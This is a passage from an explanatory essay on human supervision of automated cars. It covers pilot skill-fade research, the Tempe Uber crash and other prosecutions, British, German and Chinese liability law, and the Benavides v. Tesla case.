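| Avoiding a stall warning with false airspeed readings | 15 of 16 pilots |

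The pilots' hand-eye skills were rusty but mostly intact. Flying the arrival by hand did not make errors significantly more likely than leaving it to the autopilot. They did much worse at navigation, which only one pilot completed without any of the recorded errors. The pilots could still tune the old beacons, but they made serious mistakes when they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

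The pilots were good at noticing faults but poor at dealing with them. All 16 remarked that something was wrong with the altimeter, but five did not compare it with the other, working altimeters, and all five left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed readings were false, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times. This task was harder than the others because no instrument showed the true speed, so lost skill alone does not explain the high failure rate.

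Casner and colleagues also asked pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about. Their minds wandered from the flight 20% of the time when the computer navigated and 5% when they navigated themselves. Those whose thoughts wandered most made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and struggled longer with the false airspeed. Pilots may keep their mental skills by following what the computer does, and lose them if they stop. But with only 16 pilots, it is just as possible that those who daydreamed in the simulator made more mistakes that day without having lost any skill.

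Nobody had tested these pilots before they began to rely on automation, so we can't tell from the experiment how much skill each of them lost. Some may never have been good at diagnosing unusual faults. Pilots who said they sometimes practised such faults in training did no better than the rest, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures. The pattern is still persuasive because it matches what Mengelkoch and colleagues found when they tested people before and after a break.

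The responsible person's duty therefore affects which driving skills she keeps practising. A driver who supervises an assistance system still practises the mental part of driving, if she follows the traffic. Someone who only has to take over on request may lawfully read a novel on every motorway journey, and if she does, she practises neither the mental nor the physical part.

### Air France 447 and Asiana 214

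Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues call two well-known crashes signs of lacking manual skill. The official investigations support this only in part.

In June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot at the controls raised the nose, and the aircraft climbed and then stalled. The crew did not recover from the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

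In its 2012 final report, France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, found that the pilot's inputs had destabilised the flight path, which is a failure of manual control. But it also found that the crew had not connected the loss of speed readings with the right procedure and had never recognised the stall. The BEA listed the pilots' lack of any training in manual handling at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there, among the contributing factors. This is more a gap in training than a loss of skill. The BEA also discussed cockpit design, including a stall warning that stopped when the aircraft flew so slowly that the system classed its measurements as invalid.

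The NASA pilots faced a similar fault, and 14 of the 16 correctly lowered the nose when the first stall warning sounded. They were flying an approach in a simulator, where pilots expect something to go wrong. Even so, only five added power.

Asiana flight 214 is a better example of missing practice. In July 2013 the crew of a Boeing 777 was landing at San Francisco in clear weather, with part of the airport's guidance system out of service. The pilot flying was still learning the 777, with an instructor beside him. While trying to lose height, the pilot unintentionally put the automatic throttle into a mode that no longer controlled the speed. The aircraft became too slow and too low, and struck the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

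The US National Transportation Safety Board (2014) blamed the crew's mismanaged descent, the unintended deactivation of speed control, poor monitoring of the airspeed and a late decision to abort the landing. The contributing factors included the complexity of the automation, its inadequate description in Boeing's manuals and the airline's training, weak supervision and tiredness. The Board also found that the airline encouraged pilots to rely on automation, and that more manual flying might have helped this pilot to notice the falling speed and add power. It thus treated lack of practice as one weakness among several. The pilot's confusion about what the automation was doing was at least as important, and more manual flying would not necessarily have prevented it.

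The confusion spread in both crews even though each had at least two qualified pilots at the controls, whereas a car driver has to make sense of the situation alone.

### Whether driving is different

There are good reasons to think drivers would lose less skill than pilots. A car has a steering wheel and two or three pedals, and it moves along a surface instead of through the air. A driver immediately sees the result of every movement through the windscreen, whereas a pilot in cloud has to work out what the aircraft is doing from several dials. Most buyers of expensive automated cars will also have driven by hand for many years, and well-learned hand-eye skills of this kind lasted best in Mengelkoch and colleagues' experiment.

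Many drivers would also keep more practice than the pilots did. A long-haul captain who makes 3.5 landings a month and flies the last four minutes of each by hand does less than three hours of manual approach flying a year, while a motorist who drives by hand for one hour a week gets about 50 hours. Even with so little practice, 20 of the 27 long-haul captains in the earlier Munich paper stayed within the licensing limits.

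But an average hour of driving may not exercise the right skills. A car that drives itself on motorways leaves its owner to drive on residential streets and in car parks. She stays good at parking but gets less practice at joining fast traffic, which she may have to do when the car hands back control. Ordinary driving also involves very little hard braking or swerving, so many drivers will never have learned to do either well. These drivers have little skill to lose, and they had the same difficulty before automation.

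Experienced drivers can lose skills even without automation. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues cite a study on real roads by Duncan, Williams and Brown (1991), who concluded that an average experienced motorist may lack adequate skills that he or she once mastered. Those drivers, who had always driven by hand, may have stopped checking mirrors, for example, because nothing bad happened when they forgot. An automated car would not correct such habits.

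Drivers also lack the spare minutes, colleagues and regular tests that pilots have, so they have little chance to correct a first mistake. They have less room for error too, because a driver who steers a metre too far on a motorway enters another lane, while a rusty pilot who turns a little clumsily on an approach usually has empty air around the aircraft.

New drivers are in a worse position than any of the people in these studies. Mengelkoch and colleagues and Casner and colleagues found lasting hand-eye skill in people who had first learned it thoroughly. Bainbridge feared that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have them. Someone who passes a driving test at 18 and then buys a car that does most of the driving has basic competence but little of the experience that would make it last, so her problem is incomplete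 learning more than skill fade.

### What researchers know about drivers

There is little direct evidence on skill fade in drivers. *You Never Forget How to Drive* (Trösterer, Gärtner and colleagues, 2016) examines how drivers gain and lose skill as cars become autonomous. A later conference paper, *Driver De-Skilling and its Effect for Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2018), describes an online study in which the effects of initial learning outweighed those of de-skilling. This fits the finding that well-learned skills last. But participants in an online study don't drive a real car, so the result is weak evidence about steering and braking after long disuse.

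The same conference paper nevertheless warns that people who seldom drive may no longer have the skills for a difficult handover. The EU Urban Mobility Observatory's *Autonomous cars require good car drivers* (2018), an article on research at the University of Salzburg, goes further and states that drivers forget how to drive to some extent. That may well be true, but the article presents it as a challenge for researchers and gives no measurement of the loss. Trösterer, Meschtscherjakov and colleagues (2017) interviewed three pilots for ideas about what to do, in *What we can learn from pilots for handovers and (de)skilling*. Three interviews with pilots can suggest what to study in drivers, but can't show how much skill drivers lose.

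De Winter and Houwing (2025) point out in *Predictors of long-term knowledge retention in the driver theory test* that researchers know little about what predicts performance even in the written part of the driving test, although many people regard the knowledge it tests as an important part of driving competence.

None of these studies tested the same drivers before and after a year in which a car did most of their driving. Without such a test, any figure for how much a driver's skill fades would be a guess.

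The experiment would be simple. Researchers could take new owners of automated cars to a closed track, measure how they brake, swerve and respond to hidden hazards, and repeat the test a year later. Owners of ordinary cars would take the same tests to show how much people improve just from repeating them. Because so few people own Level 3 cars, researchers might have to start with regular users of driver assistance, who would probably lose less skill than people who read while the car drives.

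### Needed once in ten years

A future owner might get little driving practice and seldom need the skill in an emergency. Suppose, for illustration, that she travels 12,000 km a year and her car drives 80% of that distance. Suppose also that she has to take over in an emergency once every 100,000 automated kilometres, on average. These figures do not describe any existing car.

- Distance driven by the car: 12,000 × 0.8 = 9,600 km a year
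- Distance driven by hand: 12,000 − 9,600 = 2,400 km a year
- Average time between emergencies: 100,000 ÷ 9,600 = about 10.4 years

At an average of 40 km/h, 2,400 km is 60 hours of driving a year, or a little over an hour a week. She will not forget how to use the basic controls, but if those hours consist of short trips around town, she could reach her first emergency after ten years with almost no recent experience of driving at motorway speed. If emergencies occur at random, she also has a 38% chance of having none in ten years, which would give her little reason to think she needed practice.

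A new driver covering the same 2,400 km a year would take five years to gain the experience an ordinary motorist gets in one year of driving 12,000 km.

Although each owner would rarely face an emergency, a million such owners would face 96,000 a year, or about 260 a day. Most of those people would be dealing with their first.

Now suppose engineers improve the car until it drives 95% of the distance and needs help only once in a million kilometres. The owner drives 600 km a year by hand and faces an emergency about once in 88 years, so most owners will never have one. Her skill has probably declined, so suppose her chance of doing the right thing falls from 80% to 50%. Across a million owners, emergencies drop from 96,000 to 11,400 a year, and those handled badly from 19,200 to 5,700.

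Skill fade therefore does not have to make roads more dangerous, because better automation can prevent more harm than the loss of skill causes. But as automation improves, people also become less able to step in when something goes wrong, even though the law may rely on them to do so.

### Which skills are likely to last

Whether a responsible person meets the third condition depends on which skill the situation demands. The table gives a judgement for an experienced driver who has done little driving by hand for a year or more.

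| Skill | Evidence from pilots | Evidence from drivers | Likely state after long disuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic steering and braking | Fairly strong: well-learned control lasted in a before-and-after test and in working pilots | Weak: one online study | Mostly intact, perhaps clumsy at first |
| Precise control under pressure | Moderate: recent practice predicted accuracy, but the groups also differed in other ways | No long-term measurement | Noticeably worse, and poor from the start in many drivers |
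| Keeping track of traffic and planning | Moderate: pilots lost such skills in a before-and-after test, but their tasks were unlike driving | No long-term measurement | Probably worse, especially in people who read while the car drives |
| Recognising and diagnosing a failure | Moderate: even practised pilots did badly | No long-term measurement | Poor, because most owners never learned it |

An experienced driver will probably still drive well enough when her car hands back control on a clear, straight road and gives her time to settle. Her steering may be rough for a while, but small errors are unlikely to cause harm there. Most takeovers that a Level 3 car would request are of this kind, including those at the end of a motorway.

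She is much less likely to meet it in the rare emergency for which the law requires someone on board. Hard braking in the rain, a swerve between two lanes of traffic or a car that behaves strangely would require the skills that fade fastest or that she never acquired. The evidence for this comes almost entirely from pilots, and driving skills may last longer than flying skills. The uncertainty is greatest for people who learn to drive after buying an automated car, because none of these studies followed anyone who started with so little experience.

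## When the person is prosecuted: criminal responsibility and blame

A careful person can miss a silent failure, or notice it and brake too late. If a pedestrian dies as a result, the police will probably start with whoever was in the driver's seat. The fifth condition is that people who take the blame could have done what the law asked of them. A common argument holds that prosecutions for missed failures break this condition:

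1. It is just to punish someone for failing to act only if they had a fair chance to act.
2. People cannot reliably watch an automated system for rare failures.
3. It is therefore unjust to punish someone for missing one.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defended a version of the first premise in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), arguing that the law should punish only people who had the normal capacity to obey it and a fair opportunity to use that capacity. The vigilance experiments support the second premise, at least for long drives with a system that seldom fails. But the conclusion does not hold for everyone who misses a failure, as three hypothetical cases illustrate. In each, a driver with a monitoring duty is in a car that fails to brake for a pedestrian.

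Suppose a driver is watching a video in an automated vehicle and looks up one second before a crash. Nobody could stop the car in that time, but she had a fair chance to avoid the crash earlier, when she decided to start the video. Criminal law often relies on an earlier choice like this. For example, a drunk driver cannot defend himself by proving that alcohol had slowed his reactions. The premise that people can fail to keep watching the road even when they try gives her little help either, because she was not trying. She may be less to blame if months of faultless automated driving had made the video seem harmless.

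Another driver is attentive but too slow. He sees the pedestrian, waits a moment because his car usually brakes late, and presses the pedal half a second too late to stop. Both premises apply to him, and punishing him looks unjust. The law allowed him to use the system and stated that he could do so safely by paying attention. He did pay attention, which weakens the argument that he accepted the risk by switching the system on.

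The last driver did not know the car's limits. She was watching the road and had time to brake, but she believed that the car would stop for pedestrians. The second premise is irrelevant here because her attention did not fail. The first still gives her an excuse, because a fair chance to act includes knowing that she needs to. The strength of that excuse depends on why she did not know. It is good if the manufacturer's advertising suggested that the car could handle pedestrians, and weaker if she dismissed a clear warning every morning.

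The second premise is also weak as a defence because it describes how people perform over many failures, while a trial concerns one. A driver who would miss one failure in ten may have had every chance to catch the one in question. For the same reason, though, a missed failure is poor evidence of neglect. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of supervising drivers are looking at their phones and miss nine failures in ten, while the other 90% are attentive and miss one in ten. If 1,000 drivers each face a failure, 90 phone users and 90 attentive drivers will miss it. Half of the drivers who missed it were paying attention, as the law required. A court therefore needs evidence of what the driver was doing before the crash.

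### The Tempe crash

Investigators had plenty of that evidence in the best-known case. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Hers was the first recorded death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving car. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) gives the fullest account in its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

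Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with its own automated driving system. The system drove a set 11.2-mile loop by itself, but it was still under development, so an employee sat at the wheel. The company required her to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and intervene in an emergency. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 44 mph on a dry, lit street.

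The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | How the system classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
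| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the system planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the system held back its braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it kept losing the evidence that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside crosswalks, although operators told investigators that they routinely saw people do this.

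Uber's engineers built in the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. When avoiding a crash would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking, the system waited a second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The car gave the operator no alert during that second, although the design relied on her to act then. Afterwards, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

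Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever the automated system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its standard system working. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed ideal sensors, so they may overstate the system's performance.

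### What the operator did

The operator's phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. A camera inside the car showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put a phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road during the previous lap. In the last three minutes before the impact, she looked down 23 times. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg, and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

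However, she told investigators that her personal phone was in her bag and that she had been attending to the tablet she used to record unusual events. The tablet's data showed no interaction at the time.

An attentive person could probably have prevented the death. The car was leaving a bend when it first detected Herzberg, so even a careful driver might not have seen her at once. The NTSB therefore calculated from the point where the car reached the straight, 3.9 seconds before the impact and about 243 feet (74 metres) away from her. It found that an operator who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped in time. In the statistical model described earlier, an attentive supervisor without an alert took about 1.8 seconds on average to respond, which seems to leave almost no margin.

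But the 1.9-second limit looks too short. It appears to subtract the time needed to stop from the time to impact, although a car takes longer to cover the same distance when braking than at full speed. At 44 mph, with the braking that the police measured on that road, the car needed about 21 metres to stop. That left 53 metres, or 2.7 seconds at full speed, before the driver had to brake. A driver who started braking after 3 seconds would still have hit Herzberg, but at about 24 mph. The attentive but slow driver in the argument above might therefore have saved her life without stopping in time.

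### What the company did

When the operator started her training, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other noted events on a laptop. In September and October 2017 the company gave both jobs to one person. It had introduced a simpler tablet for the notes, and with one operator per car it could run more cars. The NTSB concluded that the change to one operator gave the remaining person more to do and removed a second person who might have spotted a hazard or reminded her to watch the road.

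Uber's training was much better than any the laws described earlier require of a private driver. It lasted three weeks and included a closed course with motorised dummies that crossed the road. After the training, the operator had driven the loop 73 times in automated mode, and the company had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Investigators ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor.

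The company was much weaker at checking what operators did after training. It banned phones, could dismiss operators for using them, and filmed every operator. But supervisors rarely looked at the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. Managers therefore knew that trained staff were using phones. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash.

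The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that Uber contributed by not adequately assessing safety risks, overseeing operators ineffectively, and lacking adequate measures against automation complacency. It traced all three failures to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that the Arizona transport department did not oversee testing sufficiently.

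The NTSB's investigators described the operator's long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency", which complicates the case against her because the company should have expected a typical effect. Even so, people may still be able to resist such an effect. Complacency explains why watching television felt safe, but it is a weaker excuse for doing so. The NTSB does not assign legal fault, and the order in which it lists causes does not determine how much punishment anyone deserves.

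After the crash, Uber put a second person back in each car. It installed a camera system that sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the operator looked away for several seconds. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two. The company could have taken at least some of these steps before March 2018.

### Who faced charges

The local county attorney's office had worked with Uber on a campaign against drunk driving, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. In March 2019 that county's attorney found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and left the local office to decide whether the operator was. Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

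Her conviction was fair judged on her own conduct, because she had clear instructions, a good view and time to act, and she could have left her phone alone. The outcome as a whole is harder to defend, because she had no control over the one-second delay, the disabled Volvo brakes, the empty passenger seat or the unwatched recordings, and nobody was criminally charged for those decisions.

The case also provides little guidance on private owners, because Vasquez was a paid employee testing an unfinished system and had a duty to watch it continuously. Someone whose duty is to take over on request may lawfully watch television. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided how much an employer's failures should reduce an operator's responsibility, or whether an attentive operator who braked too late would have been guilty of anything.

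### Moral crumple zones

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human operator can absorb the blame for an accident despite having had little control over the automated system. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and Air France flight 447.

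The Tempe case only partly fits Elish's idea, which concerns blame that falls on the wrong person, because Vasquez deserved some of the blame. But Elish's account explains why punishing her could make the matter seem settled. The evidence probably made this more likely. A camera had recorded Vasquez looking down, while Uber's failures were spread across engineers, managers and several years of decisions, many of which would have looked reasonable on their own.

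In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested how ordinary people divide blame. Participants read about invented crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. One was the main driver, and the other could intervene. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course, and the other wrongly took over and hit the pedestrian. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the other failed to intervene, so both made a mistake.

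When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, participants put more blame on the one that made it. When both did, they blamed the machine less than they would have blamed a human who made the same mistake. Participants readily blamed a machine that was alone at fault, so a belief that machines cannot deserve blame probably does not explain the result. The presence of a negligent human seems to have drawn attention away from the machine's error.

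A missed silent failure is such a case, because neither the car nor the person brakes. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might put too little pressure on manufacturers, and that national regulation may have to set the safety standard instead. Their participants read short stories, and the public and the press often judge from similarly brief accounts. A jury, however, hears days of evidence and receives instructions on the law, which might correct the bias.

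### Two prosecutions over driver assistance

In December 2019 a Tesla Model S left a motorway in Gardena, near Los Angeles, ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing two people. The driver, Kevin Aziz Riad, was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. California prosecutors charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest, accepting conviction without admitting guilt, and received probation. The case was probably the first felony prosecution in the United States of a driver who was using a widely sold assistance system.

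The case shows that switching on driver assistance does not move criminal responsibility to the car. Prosecutors did not mention Autopilot in the charging documents. At a preliminary hearing, a Tesla engineer testified that sensors had detected a hand on the wheel, but the data showed no braking in the six minutes before the crash. The hand on the wheel therefore did not establish that Riad was supervising the car. An attentive driver had far longer to react to the end of a motorway and a red light than to a pedestrian stepping out between vans, so a conviction here was easier to justify than one for failing to notice such a pedestrian. But because there was no contested trial, the case set no precedent on how much a driver may rely on driver assistance, and it did not concern an automated driving system.

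The Chinese case involved no crash. A man surnamed Wang switched on his car's driver assistance after drinking. He had fitted a device that imitated a hand gripping the steering wheel, according to The Star's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology* (2026). He then moved to the passenger seat and fell asleep. The car stopped near its destination and blocked the road, and passers-by found him and called the police. Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026) reports that a court convicted him of dangerous driving, sentenced him to a month and 15 days of detention, and fined him 4,000 yuan (about $580).

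On 13 February 2026 the Supreme People's Court published the case as guiding case number 271. Chinese courts should refer to guiding cases when they decide similar cases, and a former judge quoted by the Supreme People's Court Monitor, a blog about the court, calls them "de facto binding". Under the ruling, someone who cheats the monitoring in a car with driver assistance and moves to another seat is still responsible as the driver. *China sees drop in traffic cases in 2025, clarifies driver liability* (Cao, 2026) reports that the court also complained of people who use their phones or sleep while the car steers.

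Blaming Wang is easy to defend as fair because he chose to drink, to fit the device and to leave his seat, and he needed no special vigilance to avoid doing any of these. The ruling does not settle how a court should treat a sober driver who was watching but reacted too late. It also does not cover a Level 3 car, whose driver is not performing the driving task while the system is on.

Another case in the same batch may help the attentive driver more, although it did not involve automation. In guiding case 269, a court acquitted a man whom the police had held responsible for a crash because he fled the scene. According to Wei's report for the *People's Daily* (2026), judges must examine what caused the crash, and fleeing afterwards does not count if it contributed nothing. If courts apply the same reasoning to assisted driving, a prosecutor will have to show not only that a driver's hands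 were off the wheel but also that this lapse contributed to the crash.

The Chinese law journal article *Criminal Liability for Traffic Accidents in the Scenario of AI-Assisted Driving* argues that courts should consider a driver's justified reliance on the system when they decide how much care the driver owed. It also argues that carmakers and software suppliers could be charged with negligently causing injury or death if they could have foreseen the defect with the technology of the time. This would spread the blame more widely than the Arizona prosecutors did. But courts would find it difficult to decide when reliance is justified, and reliance will seem more justified the better a system usually works.

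### What penalties can deter

Even if punishment is sometimes unfair, one might defend it as a way to keep people attentive. A driver who knows she could go to prison may leave her phone in her bag. This is a good reason to keep penalties for gross neglect, because the threat of punishment can deter people from choosing to pick up a phone, drink, fit a device to fool the sensors or climb into the back seat.

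The threat of punishment helps much less when the person is already trying to pay attention. It cannot shorten the time he needs to realise that the car is not going to brake, and it may not stop his attention from fading after half an hour. It might even lead him to intervene whenever he is in doubt, which has its own risks.

Prosecutions after fatal crashes are also a weak deterrent, because each driver reasonably expects not to crash. In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that people are deterred more by the certainty of being caught than by the severity of the punishment. Uber's operators could be fired for using a phone, but managers seldom checked, and some operators took the risk and were caught. A camera that reports every long look away from the road makes a mild penalty nearly certain. Such reporting would be a serious intrusion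 for private drivers, but a car can instead switch off its assistance for the rest of the trip without reporting the driver.

The law can also punish the driver's choice even when no one has died, as the Chinese court did with Wang. This is also fairer, because two drivers who watch the same film on the same road make the same choice, even if a pedestrian steps out in front of only one of them.

### The British immunity

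Britain has gone furthest in protecting the person in the driver's seat. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a user-in-charge does not commit an offence because of the way the car drives while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. The immunity covers dangerous and careless driving, speeding and running a red light. For example, a user-in-charge who is reading when the car fails to recognise a pedestrian is not criminally liable for the car's driving.

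The immunity does not cover duties that have little to do with steering or braking. The responsible person must still insure the car, keep it roadworthy, secure the load, make sure children wear seat belts, stay fit to drive, and stop and give her details after a collision. She can also still commit parking offences. In their 2022 final report, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission also recommended that anyone who deliberately overrides the car's safeguards should lose the immunity. Wang's steering-wheel device would be an obvious example.

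The immunity ends when she takes control or when the transition period runs out, whichever comes first. Suppose a car gives her 10 seconds to take over after an alert. If it hits a cyclist after 4 seconds, while she is putting down her book, she is still immune. If she takes the wheel after 6 seconds and swerves into another car, she was the driver at the time of the crash. If she does nothing, she acquires a driver's responsibilities after 10 seconds. The car must be able to deal safely with her failure to respond, but she could face a charge if, for example, it stops in a motorway lane because she ignored the alert.

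This is fair only if 10 seconds is enough. The takeover experiments suggest that most people would have their hands on the wheel by then, but many would not yet be driving well. When British courts judge careless driving, they consider circumstances the accused could be expected to know about, so a court could allow for her having just looked up from a book. How much it would allow is unknown, because no such case can arise until the government authorises a car.

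The Law Commissions considered and rejected making the user-in-charge also liable for failing to notice a danger that the car did not warn of. Their main reason was research on human attention suggesting that people who are not driving cannot reliably spot such dangers. A duty to notice would also have contradicted the permission to look away, since the user could obey it only by watching the road.

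One drawback of this protection is that it gives a user-in-charge no legal reason to act when she notices a silent failure. If she sees a pedestrian whom the car has missed, she keeps her immunity by doing nothing but legally becomes the driver if she grabs the wheel. Most people would surely try to save the pedestrian anyway, but the law might reassure them by protecting reasonable attempts that go wrong.

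Second, a family may see nobody convicted after a death that would have led to a trial if a human had been driving. The Act puts responsibility on the company that obtained the authorisation. The government can fine the company, order it to make changes and withdraw the authorisation. The company and its senior managers can also be prosecuted for withholding safety information or giving false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. An honest mistake in the software would not normally be a crime, which may disappoint the family but applies the same standard of fairness to engineers as to drivers.

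### Laws that keep the occupant as driver

German law works differently, and the result is less certain. The Road Traffic Act treats the person who switches on the automated function as the driver, even while the system is steering. She has no general immunity and could be charged with negligent homicide after a death. But because the Act lets her look away from the road, prosecutors could hardly treat reading as negligent in itself. They would have to show that she ignored a request to take over or missed an obvious sign that she needed to.

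In the case of the pedestrian whom the car mistook for background, a German court would probably acquit the driver, whereas a British court would never try her. The German driver may still go through months of investigation before she learns whether a prosecutor thinks the danger was obvious. Slovakia requires drivers to take over in a critical situation even without a request, which could expose them to a greater risk, depending on how courts interpret "critical".

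Colorado's vetoed bill would have been harsher still, because it made no exception for errors that a careful monitor could not have caught. Its fines were small, but if someone died, a breach of the monitoring duty might also have supported a more serious charge.

### When punishment is fair

The argument that prosecution is unfair therefore fails for Vasquez and Wang, and probably for Riad, who all had ample opportunity to do what the law required. It succeeds for an attentive driver who brakes too late, and usually for one who was never told about the car's limits. A law meets the fifth condition if prosecutors have to prove that the person made an avoidable choice, such as starting a video or ignoring a clear alert, and not merely that the person failed to correct the car's mistake.

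On this test, the British rule for users-in-charge is the fairest of those compared here, though its fairness in the seconds just after a takeover is less certain. The German rule is fair if courts read "obvious" narrowly. A monitoring duty can be fair if it punishes people for refusing to watch. But if legislators impose that duty on drivers of highly reliable cars, they should expect that some drivers who hit a pedestrian will have been watching the road.

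## Who pays for the injury: civil liability, insurance and evidence

An attentive driver who brakes half a second too late does not deserve prison, but the pedestrian he hits still has medical bills and lost wages. Civil law determines who pays for these losses. A claimant has to show only that her account is more likely than not to be true, a lower standard than in a criminal trial, and a court can divide the cost between several people or companies.

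### Four routes to compensation

An injured pedestrian can sue the person in the car for negligence. She has to prove that he took less care than a reasonable person would have, and that this caused her injury. A duty to monitor the driving makes her case easier, because someone who was reading at the time plainly broke it. If he only had to take over on request and the car never issued a request, she has little basis for claiming negligence. Under either duty, a driver who did everything a reasonable person could have done was not negligent, so she has to seek compensation from someone else.

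Faded skill is no excuse in civil law, however. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held a learner driver to the standard of a competent and experienced one. By the same reasoning, a driver who takes the wheel after a year of automated driving and swerves into the next lane would be liable even if they did their best. Lord Denning, one of the judges, based his decision partly on the fact that drivers must carry insurance, so an insurer would usually pay.

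If the person in the vehicle is at work, as a robotaxi's safety driver is, an injured pedestrian can sue the employer. Employers generally have to pay for their employees' negligence at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. A duty to intervene exposes the company to more claims, because it can be sued whenever an operator carelessly fails to intervene. Uber settled with Elaine Herzberg's husband and daughter less than two weeks after the Tempe crash, so no court decided what the company owed them.

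Some countries make the vehicle's keeper or insurer pay without proof that anyone was careless. An injured pedestrian's claim then depends much less on what the person on board was required to do. The duty to intervene matters mostly afterwards, when the insurer tries to recover its money from whoever was at fault.

The injured person can also sue the maker for selling a defective product. In many legal systems she does not have to prove carelessness, only that the design or the warnings were not safe enough and that this caused her injury. A human's duty to intervene helps the maker more than anyone else, because the maker can argue that the human should have prevented the crash and was therefore its real cause, or should at least bear most of the cost. It can also argue that buyers do not expect a car to handle alone what the law tells a human to watch for. Colorado's vetoed bill would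 have given makers of automated trucks these arguments whenever a monitor missed an error, even one that few careful people could have caught.

### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury weighed these arguments in 2025 in a case about driver assistance, which required the driver to watch the road throughout. The case therefore does not settle what a maker owes when the law lets the driver look away.

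On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home to Key Largo in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone during a call to an airline and bent down to pick it up, according to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon, a 22-year-old student, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

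The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) records the facts both sides accepted. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee had pressed the accelerator and was travelling at 62 mph. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound an alert or brake. Autopilot switched itself off, with a visual alert, about 1.65 seconds before the crash. The car was then about 46 metres from the Tahoe and needed about 55 metres to stop under hard braking, so even immediate hard braking would not have stopped it in time.

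McGee would have had much more time than that if he had been looking. He admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away, which he would have covered in about 11 seconds at his speed. He also accepted that stopping at signs was his job and not the car's, but he said he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

The claimants' lawyers blamed the car's design for letting drivers switch on Autopilot where it was not meant to work, including this two-lane country road, and for doing too little to keep them attentive. In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention, and he often restarted it by shifting into park and back into drive. He had already done so once on the trip that ended in the crash.

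Judge Beth Bloom allowed the claims over design and warnings to go to trial. She wrote that McGee's admitted fault did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025). She dismissed the claims that Tesla had built the car wrongly or negligently misrepresented it.

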